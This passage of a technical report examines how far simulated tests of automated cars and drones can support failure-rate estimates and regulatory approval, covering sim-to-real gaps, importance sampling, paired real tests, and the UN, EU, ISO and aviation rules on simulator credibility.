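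With a simulated failure rate of 0.01%, a 1% mismatch in situations and a 0.5% mismatch in response, the real failure rate could be as high as 1.51%. This is the worst case, and the real rate may be much lower. More runs would hardly reduce the limit, since even a simulated rate of zero would leave it at 1.5%. To prove a real rate below 0.02%, the developer would have to show that the two mismatches together come to less than 0.01%, or one run in 10,000.

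Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, similarly split the gap for learned control software into a mismatch in the starting situation and a mismatch in how the world responds to each action. In their formula, the response mismatch counts for more when the software's actions have longer-lasting effects, because the simulation can depart from reality at every step. A 20-second run at 20 ticks a second has 400 steps, so keeping the mismatch over the whole run below 0.5% requires an average mismatch per step of at most about 0.001%.

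This measure of the response mismatch can be needlessly pessimistic. If the real car always stops one centimetre later than the simulated one, their exact positions never match and the total variation distance is 100%, although their verdicts may always match. Testers can get a more useful limit by comparing verdicts.

Measuring how often a simulator's verdicts differ from reality requires real tests. If 600 randomly chosen situations all give the same verdict in simulation as on a track, the disagreement rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Published comparisons with real vehicles used far fewer situations and found much more disagreement.

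It is even harder to establish an upper limit on the physical gap between simulation and reality. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) shows that the largest gap in a sample of tests is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If a drone team flies 59 randomly chosen manoeuvres and compares each with its simulation, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such manoeuvres have a gap no larger than the largest it saw. The rest could have much larger gaps.

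### Importance sampling

Simulating ordinary traffic is a slow way to measure a rare event. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), which studies power cuts, the number of runs needed to estimate a rare event's probability to within 10% is about 400 divided by that probability. Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so if each mile counts as one run, estimating their crash rate this precisely would take more than 130 million simulated miles.

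Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Each run gets a weight w, which is how often its situation occurs in real traffic divided by how often it occurs in the test:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the software under test crashes in 20% of those cases. Its true crash rate from cut-ins is then 0.002% per trip. The tester puts a cut-in into half of 1,000 runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 runs end in a crash, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.002%, which matches the true rate. Without importance sampling, the tester would need more than five million runs for an equally precise estimate.

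The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the weights. If the weights assume that dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000, but they actually happen on one in 1,000, every weight is ten times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. The estimate would still look precise, because its error bars reflect only the variation between runs.

The estimate can also be wrong if the system fails in situations that the tester thought harmless. The 500 runs without a cut-in each have a weight of about 2, so a crash in one of them adds 2 / 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the cut-in crashes together. If such crashes happen on one ordinary trip in 100,000, they make up a third of the true crash rate, but the 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none.

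When the test changes how other drivers behave at every step, the weight is the product of one ratio per step, so small errors multiply. If each ratio is 5% too high, the weight after 100 steps is about 130 times too large. Testers sometimes cap extreme weights to steady the estimate. Tangri and Calliess, who do this in a related method, point out that capping can only lower the estimated cost of failures, which makes the software look safer than it is.

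The University of Michigan has applied the technique to a complete driving program. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated traffic that is trained on recordings of human drivers and includes their lapses of attention. At each dangerous moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. The weights then correct for this increase.

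*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested a recent version of Autoware on a virtual copy of the university's test track in TeraSim, the team's own simulator. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data.

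That match shows that the simulated drivers crash into each other about as often as real ones, but not that they react realistically to a driverless car that behaves oddly. For example, Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts in the simulation, a fault its developers later fixed. The method also uses a model of human driving, in place of the software under test, to decide which moments are dangerous, so it may not add more tests where only the software has trouble.

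Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, this version of Autoware would still be about 100 times worse than a human driver, so the conclusion that it was far from ready holds. Judging a program with a crash rate close to a human driver's would require a far more accurate estimate. The result also applies only to roads with a 30-mile-an-hour limit, in daylight and fair weather.

### Why failures found by search give no rate

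The automated searches described earlier also make failures common, but they usually keep no weights to correct for this. An evolutionary search that finds 100 crashes in 1,000 runs may have found 100 versions of one situation that occurs once in ten years. The share of runs that fail mostly reflects how well the search finds failures.

Most studies in the survey by Zhong and colleagues aimed to find more failures, or worse ones. One exception, a 2020 study by Norden and colleagues, used importance sampling in CARLA to estimate how often openpilot got into critical situations.

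Even a carefully designed set of hard tests does not give a failure rate. Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, with more tests where a crash was harder to avoid. The software passed six. It hit the pedestrian or cyclist in 79% of the tests in which one crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The 79% is not a crash rate, because the tests left out the many crossings that need little or no reaction.

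Searches may also exaggerate danger by making other road users behave unrealistically. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulations built to provoke crashes often leave out the emergency response of a real driver, who notices the danger and tries to avoid it.

A search that finds no failures doesn't give a limit of 3/n on the failure rate, because that formula requires random runs. But a search can still help estimate a rate. If it shows that the car fails when a pedestrian pauses for two to three seconds in the road, the tester can use traffic recordings to estimate how often pedestrians do that, then run random tests within that range to estimate how often the car fails. Multiplying the two estimates gives the failure rate from that cause.

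### Combining simulated runs with a few real ones

Since 2025, several research groups have combined simulated and real tests. They run a large number of situations in simulation, repeat a random selection of them in reality, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. The version known as prediction-powered inference uses this estimate:

real average ≈ average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

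Suppose software passes 96% of 2,000 simulated tests, and testers repeat 100 of those tests on a track. If the software passed 95 of those 100 in simulation but passes only 90 on the track, the correction is −5 percentage points, and the estimated real pass rate is 91%. A simulator with a constant bias is as useful here as an unbiased one, because the correction removes the bias, but the simulated results have to help predict the real ones.

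Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined real and simulated tests of a robot arm that picks up objects. They ran 60 tests both on the real robot and in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator, and up to 700 more in simulation alone. For one control program, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from about 25% more real tests. For another program, tested from three starting positions where it nearly always did well, the correlation was close to zero and the simulation saved no real tests.

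Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a similar method called control variates, which also adjusts how much the simulated results count. The variance of their estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is the variance from n real tests alone multiplied by:

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

Here ρ is the correlation and k is the number of extra simulated tests. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 can reduce the number of real tests needed by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 81%.

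Luo and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA, tested whether simulated runs can reduce the number of real tests needed, using recordings of real driving at intersections and simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. The real and simulated measurements of how close the car came to the nearest other vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, their estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the method gained almost nothing. Training a network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance of the estimate still fell by only 6%, partly because the training used up 50 of the pairs. That reduction is equivalent to adding about 13 real tests to the 200 they had.

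The intersection result concerns an average distance, not a crash rate. If the real car crashes in one out of 1,000 situations that the simulated car passes, there is an 87% chance that 138 pairs include no such crash. The correction would then be zero, and the combined estimate would equal the simulated rate. By the 3/n formula, 138 pairs without a disagreement show only that hidden failures occur in less than about 2.2% of cases. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers averages, and that measuring rare extremes and testing known weaknesses are separate tasks.

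Both methods assume that the paired situations are a random sample of the situations the vehicle will meet. Luo and colleagues admit that real test drives often concentrate on interesting or dangerous scenes. Badithela and colleagues had a related problem, because their 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, only roughly matched the additional simulated objects, which came from a separate online library. They also warn that the error bars from control variates may be too narrow when there are few real tests, and in one experiment the bars became less reliable as they added simulated runs.

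*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) pairs real robot tests with simulations built from Gaussians. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to estimate the failure rate around each scenario, which helps testers choose what to run next on the real system.

### Situations nobody modelled

If a situation never occurs in the simulator, none of these methods can estimate how often the software fails in it. Importance sampling would have to give the situation an infinite weight. The total variation distance includes missing situations in principle, but testers can't measure the frequency of something they haven't thought of. Paired tests help only if the random sample of real situations includes the missing one.

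Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows that a missed situation can be an ordinary one. The company recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing, according to the US road safety regulator. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 illegal passes since the school year began in August, including five after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

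Waymo's tests did not keep the fault off the road, but that alone doesn't show why. Its simulator might have lacked school buses, or it might have included them but modelled the signals or the car's response wrongly. The company might also have missed the fault for reasons unrelated to simulation.

The fault occurred very roughly once per 100,000 miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts Waymo's driving in Austin at about 7.3 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or some 2 million miles in three months. Waymo's cars made nineteen passes of school buses in that distance. A random sample of 10,000 miles would have had a 90% chance of containing none, but a tester who thought of school buses could have staged the situation in an afternoon.

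Testers can go beyond the pattern matching described earlier to look for situations nobody thought of. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* also uses a network that turns each scene into a point, with similar scenes close together. A recorded scene far from every simulated one may be a situation the tests have missed. However, the network only receives the information its designers chose to store, such as each road user's type, lane, position and speed. A school bus with flashing lights would look to the network like any other stationary vehicle unless someone had thought to record the lights.

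### Software updates and new surroundings

A statistical limit applies only to the software version that engineers tested. Even a small update can introduce a failure, so they have to start the 3,000 clean runs again. This is easy in simulation, but the paired real tests are harder to repeat. Developers can't simply reuse the old correction, because a new version may rely on something that the simulator models badly, such as lidar reflections from a dark car.

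Tangri and Calliess propose a way to approve a long series of updates without road-testing each new version. The method takes recordings of the current version in service and gives more weight to those in which that version acted as the new one would have. From these it calculates an upper bound on the new version's average amount of unsafe behavior, such as time spent above a speed limit, and approves the update only if the bound is low enough. Allowing a 5% risk of error for every update would eventually lead to approving a bad one, so the method divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. In the simplest form, the first test gets half of this risk, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, which keeps the sum within the fixed total.

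In the experiments, the average safety cost stayed within its limit on three benchmark tasks. One simulator stood in for the real world in all of them, so there is no evidence yet from a real vehicle. The method also needs software that chooses its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Much conventional driving software always does the same thing in the same situation, so a recording of the old version braking gives no information about what would have happened if a new version had swerved.

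Tangri and Calliess also assume that conditions stay the same, but they can change for any vehicle in service, for example when a city rebuilds its junctions or a company expands to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* lists 648 reported robotaxi crashes in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. That works out to about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The mileage for each city is estimated from its share of Waymo's miles since launch, which probably makes the rate look too high in a newer market like Austin and too low in Phoenix. The true difference between the cities is therefore probably smaller, but the failure rate in one city is still a poor predictor of the rate in another.

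Simulation is useful for estimating a car's failure rate in a new city if the tester has kept separate results for each kind of situation. If the software fails in 2% of left turns across traffic, and recordings from the new city show that such turns are twice as common there, the tester can recalculate the overall rate in minutes. The new figure leaves out whatever is unique to that city, such as a tram line or an unfamiliar kind of road sign. Only driving there will reveal those, so a developer needs to keep measuring the real failure rate after launch, which regulators increasingly require.

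## What must a simulator show before regulators accept its results?

A regulator who relies on a simulated test has to trust the simulator as well as the driving software. Under the newest rules, the manufacturer must show that its simulator is good enough for a stated purpose, but the rules set no minimum accuracy. CARLA and AirSim come with very little of the evidence needed to show this.

### Two UN texts with different dates

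On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving. Their technical requirements are the same, but they belong to separate treaties because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

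GTR 26 became official on the day of the vote. Twelve members voted for it and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give a written reason if it can't.

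R185 is still a draft. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, R185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The notice contradicts UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which gave a date about a month after the June vote.

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which allow up to 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March, but only for automated valet parking at 30 km/h or less. The United States has no plan this concrete. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods.

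### What the UN rules require of a simulator

Under both UN texts, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers how it develops and maintains the driving system. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The evidence comes from virtual, track and road tests. After launch, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles. The system must at least match the standard of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

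Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these management and monitoring duties than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The texts take the same approach to simulators. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and all the programs connected to it) and identify its limitations.

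According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft of GTR 26 also requires manufacturers to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and to explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The draft does not prescribe a level of realism, but the quality of the simulation must be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and the title is premature, since R185 is not yet in force and GTR 26 needs national adoption.

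Simulated results also can't stand alone. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, which sells test software, quotes the paragraph under which assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. The manufacturer chooses its own coverage measure and target and has to justify both.

Authorities may run some confirmatory tests in simulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation under which these tests are expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. An authority that uses the manufacturer's own simulator will repeat any error the simulator makes, so its check would be much weaker than a track test.

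The UN's guidance on interpreting these requirements is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after R185 is due to take effect.

### A credibility assessment, step by step

The most detailed public procedure comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains how a manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible under the EU's 2022 rules. The guidance is voluntary and draws heavily on NASA's standard for models and simulations, written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

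The assessment starts with the intended use. Ciuffo and colleagues adapt a four-level scale from a project on certifying helicopters:

1. Engineers use the simulator to develop the system and get no credit towards approval.
2. They use it to explore the system's behaviour and choose the critical cases for physical tests.
3. Simulated tests count as evidence for part of the required testing, and physical tests cover the rest.
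4. Simulation replaces the physical tests.

A team that wants to use CARLA to choose which pedestrian crossings to stage on a track is at level 2. If it wants CARLA's passes to count towards approval, it is at level 3 and needs much more evidence. The amount of evidence also depends on what could happen if the simulator is wrong. An error in a test of automatic braking could kill someone, so it needs a fuller assessment than an error in a test of how smoothly the car parks.

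The manufacturer also records where each value in the model came from and how accurate the measuring equipment was. A model can't be more accurate than its data. If the team measured tyre grip to within 10%, for example, its simulated stopping distances are also uncertain by about 10%.

Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. The simulator's maker usually tests the code, but the applicant has to obtain the evidence of those tests. The applicant also shortens the time step until the results stop changing. In the earlier braking example, halving the step to 0.05 seconds cut the stopping distance from 14.5 to 14.1 metres, so the result had not yet settled.

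Validation compares the simulator with the physical world. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that engineers check each part separately and then the whole toolchain. For the vehicle model, they list manoeuvres such as braking with different pedal positions, slowly tightening a turn and suddenly turning the wheel. For the sensors, engineers can compare simulated and real lidar points directly, or compare what the perception software detects in each.

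Developers test the complete toolchain in three stages. First they rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator and compare the simulated and real sensor data. Then they compare the objects that the software detects in each version along the same path. In the last stage, the software drives the simulated car itself. A mismatch that appears only in this stage probably comes from the vehicle model, the timing or the feedback between the software and the simulated car.

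Validation scenarios should differ from those engineers used to tune the model. The applicant also has to state the conditions under which the comparison with track tests holds. If all the track tests were at 20 to 50 km/h on dry asphalt, a simulated run on a wet road at 70 km/h is an extrapolation, and the applicant has to say so.

Engineers commonly compare two recordings by lining them up at the moment when each signal first reaches a set level, but this suggested technique can hide an important delay. Suppose the real car brakes exactly like the simulated one but 0.3 seconds later. The aligned braking curves match, although at 50 km/h the real car stops 4.2 metres further on. Engineers therefore need to measure the delay separately.

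The applicant then estimates the uncertainty of the results, often by running the test many times with values drawn from the measured ranges. In the earlier example, the car passed a single run with the central braking value and no delay. But if every value in the braking and delay ranges is equally likely, it hits the pedestrian in about 70% of runs.

Version control covers all these steps. The applicant records the version of the simulator, the operating system and any outside software. For as long as it supports the driving system, it also keeps the data needed to rerun the tests. On the NASA scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a nearly unchanged simulator scores 4 and one with major changes scores 1. Moving from CARLA 0.9.16 to 1.0, which has a new engine and new physics, would probably score 1, and the team would have to repeat much of its validation.

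The guidance includes scores for summarising the assessment but sets no pass mark. One method rates six categories from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, mean and highest scores. A simulator with scores of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0 has a respectable-looking mean of 2, even if the 0 is for validation, so it makes sense to look at the lowest score first. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every combination of tools, so the manufacturer justifies a target and agrees it with the authority.

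### ISO/PAS 34506

In October 2026, the standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for qualifying virtual test environments. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies an environment by its performance, development and use, so a simulator with accurate physics could still fall short if nobody controlled its versions or if a team used it for a purpose it was not qualified for.

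Its scope excludes individual sensor and vehicle models and the performance of the driving system. A team could qualify its CARLA set-up and still have to prove separately that the radar model is sound and that the simulated car brakes like the real one. Ciuffo and colleagues point to other ISO standards, ISO 19364, ISO 19365 and ISO 22140, for comparing a vehicle model with a real car in steady and sudden turns. Manufacturers shouldn't present the qualification of a test environment as evidence that the car is safe.

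### CARLA and AirSim as downloaded

Neither simulator comes with a credibility file for any particular vehicle. The table lists what a team would have to add before it asked an authority to count the results:

| Evidence needed | As downloaded | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A general research tool | A written purpose, with the speeds, weather and manoeuvres it covers |
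| Controlled version | Public releases whose physics may change | A frozen copy of the simulator, engine, maps, assets and graphics driver |
| Vehicle model | Generic cars in CARLA, a drone in idealised air in AirSim | Measured mass, grip, brakes and delays for a car; wind, vibration and ground effects for a drone |
| Sensors | Clean cameras, simplified radar, noise from datasheets | Recordings from the real sensors in scenes that the simulator reproduces |
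| Place | Mostly invented towns or game scenery | A measured copy of the roads or airspace in the operational design domain |
| Repeatability | No record for the team's computer | Repeated runs at several processor loads, with a stated tolerance |
| Uncertainty | One default value for most parameters | Measured ranges, and runs that cover them |

The repeatability record matters more than the Joint Research Centre's guidance suggests. Ciuffo and colleagues describe software-in-the-loop tests as deterministic, meaning that one run is enough and engineers can't calculate a confidence interval. But the repeated CARLA runs described earlier often ended in different infractions, so this assumption is unsafe. A team using CARLA should compare a set of simulated runs with a set of real ones.

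Open source code makes some of these requirements easier to meet. A team can read the physics code, test it and keep a working copy for years, which it can't always do with a commercial product. But no supplier is obliged to provide the missing evidence. ASAM lists long-term support as a requirement for test tools, and Microsoft no longer maintains the original AirSim, so a team that chose AirSim would have to maintain it themselves or switch to a successor and validate that.

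No approval made public so far appears to rest on results from CARLA or AirSim, but some may exist, since authorities seldom publish the test files behind an approval. The law allows simulation results in some areas. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that leave the driver responsible, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

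### What aviation authorities accept for drones

Aviation has accepted some simulated evidence for much longer, but for narrow purposes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets applicants replace some crash tests of aircraft seats with a computer model if they have first compared the model with physical tests. Engineers who validate these seat models use one of the measures of agreement that Ciuffo and colleagues suggest for cars.

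For drones, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases the evidence it requires on the risk of the flight. Operators of medium-risk flights use a method called SORA, which sets three levels of assurance for each safety measure. At the lowest level, the operator's declaration is generally enough. At the middle level, the operator needs supporting evidence, which under EASA's guidance can be simulation, testing, analysis, inspection, design review or operating experience. An operator who uses simulation has to justify that the simulated environment is valid. At the highest level, a competent third party checks the evidence.

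AirSim could therefore contribute to a European application, for example to show that a drone stays inside its permitted area when it loses its radio link. The operator would have to support this with real flights. In the SaFUZZ tests described earlier, the faults that did not recur on real drones were in the geofence and the failsafe, the functions this example depends on.

The FAA has relied more on flight tests. For Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which received a type certificate in 2022, it required the company to show durability and reliability by flying it, with no failure that caused a loss of control or took the drone outside its permitted area. Engineers can use a simulator to find faults before these tests, but simulated hours can't replace the flights.

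Collision avoidance is an exception, because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions between aircraft. The FAA evaluated its ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which includes a version for small drones, on very large numbers of simulated encounters generated by statistical models fitted to radar recordings of real air traffic. The simulations test only whether the system's advice reduces the risk of collision, which requires accurate flight paths but no camera images. This method is closer to the importance sampling used in car testing than to flying a simulated drone through a forest in AirSim.

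### Are the rules too weak?

The main complaint is that the UN rules require documentation of a simulator's accuracy but set no minimum. London suggests that the regulators avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it. That is a good reason not to set one number for all simulators, but without a threshold each authority must decide how much inaccuracy to accept. Two authorities could judge the same evidence differently, and under the 1958 agreement the other members would recognise the more lenient authority's approval.

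In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in R185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has raised a related problem with systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because engineers may be unable to explain or reproduce the system's decisions. If engineers can't explain in the safety case why the car behaves as it does, they have to rely more on tests, and so on the simulator.

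A separate UN group is considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. Its May 2026 workshop did not settle questions about credibility levels, safety margins and auditors' skills, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Participants also wanted virtual testing to remain an alternative to physical testing.

The statistics can also favour weak evidence. One test in the Joint Research Centre's guidance starts from the assumption that the model is accurate, and rejects it only if the real results differ clearly enough. The test statistic is:

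t = (real mean − simulated value) × √N / s

In a t-test of a simulator against real runs, t is the difference between the simulated result and the real average, divided by s/√N, where N is the number of real runs and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the simulated car stops in 13.8 metres, while real cars need 15.3 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. With 5 real runs, t is 2.24, below the usual limit of 2.78, so the simulator passes. With 20 runs, t is 4.47 against a limit of 2.09, and it fails. A team can therefore pass by testing less, even though its simulator predicts a safe stop for a pedestrian 15 metres away whom the average real car would hit. A better rule would require the applicant to show that the difference is smaller than a stated limit, because extra runs would then help an accurate simulator pass.

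### Are they too costly for open tools?

OICA, the carmakers' international association, has pressed for clearer or more flexible duties. It proposed clarifying the rules on keeping data from simulator validation. This proposal appears to be the document that experts later found missing from the draft and put back in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) and *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that OICA has offered a "multi-layer approach" to virtual tests in other vehicle rules, as an alternative to a British and European Commission proposal based on R185.

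For a small team using free software, physical tests account for most of the cost. At the pace of the Californian track tests, the 600 paired runs that could show a disagreement rate below 0.5% would take about 96 person-days, not counting the time to set up each scenario. A large manufacturer can easily do this, but a university group or a start-up with one shuttle may not be able to.

A commercial simulator removes only part of this burden. rFpro, for example, validates its lighting, fog and camera models and documents their limits, and it can spread the cost over many customers. CARLA's users would have to do that work themselves or share it. But no supplier can know how a particular shuttle brakes or how its lidar responds to a black car, so the customer has to pay to test these things whichever simulator it uses.

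Teams could reduce the remaining work by sharing it. One group could publish its time-step checks and repeatability measurements for a fixed CARLA release, along with the scripts to rerun them, and other teams could confirm the results on their own computers. A team that uses CARLA only to choose its track tests needs far less evidence than one that wants to replace those tests with simulation, and a falsification search can already help it choose.
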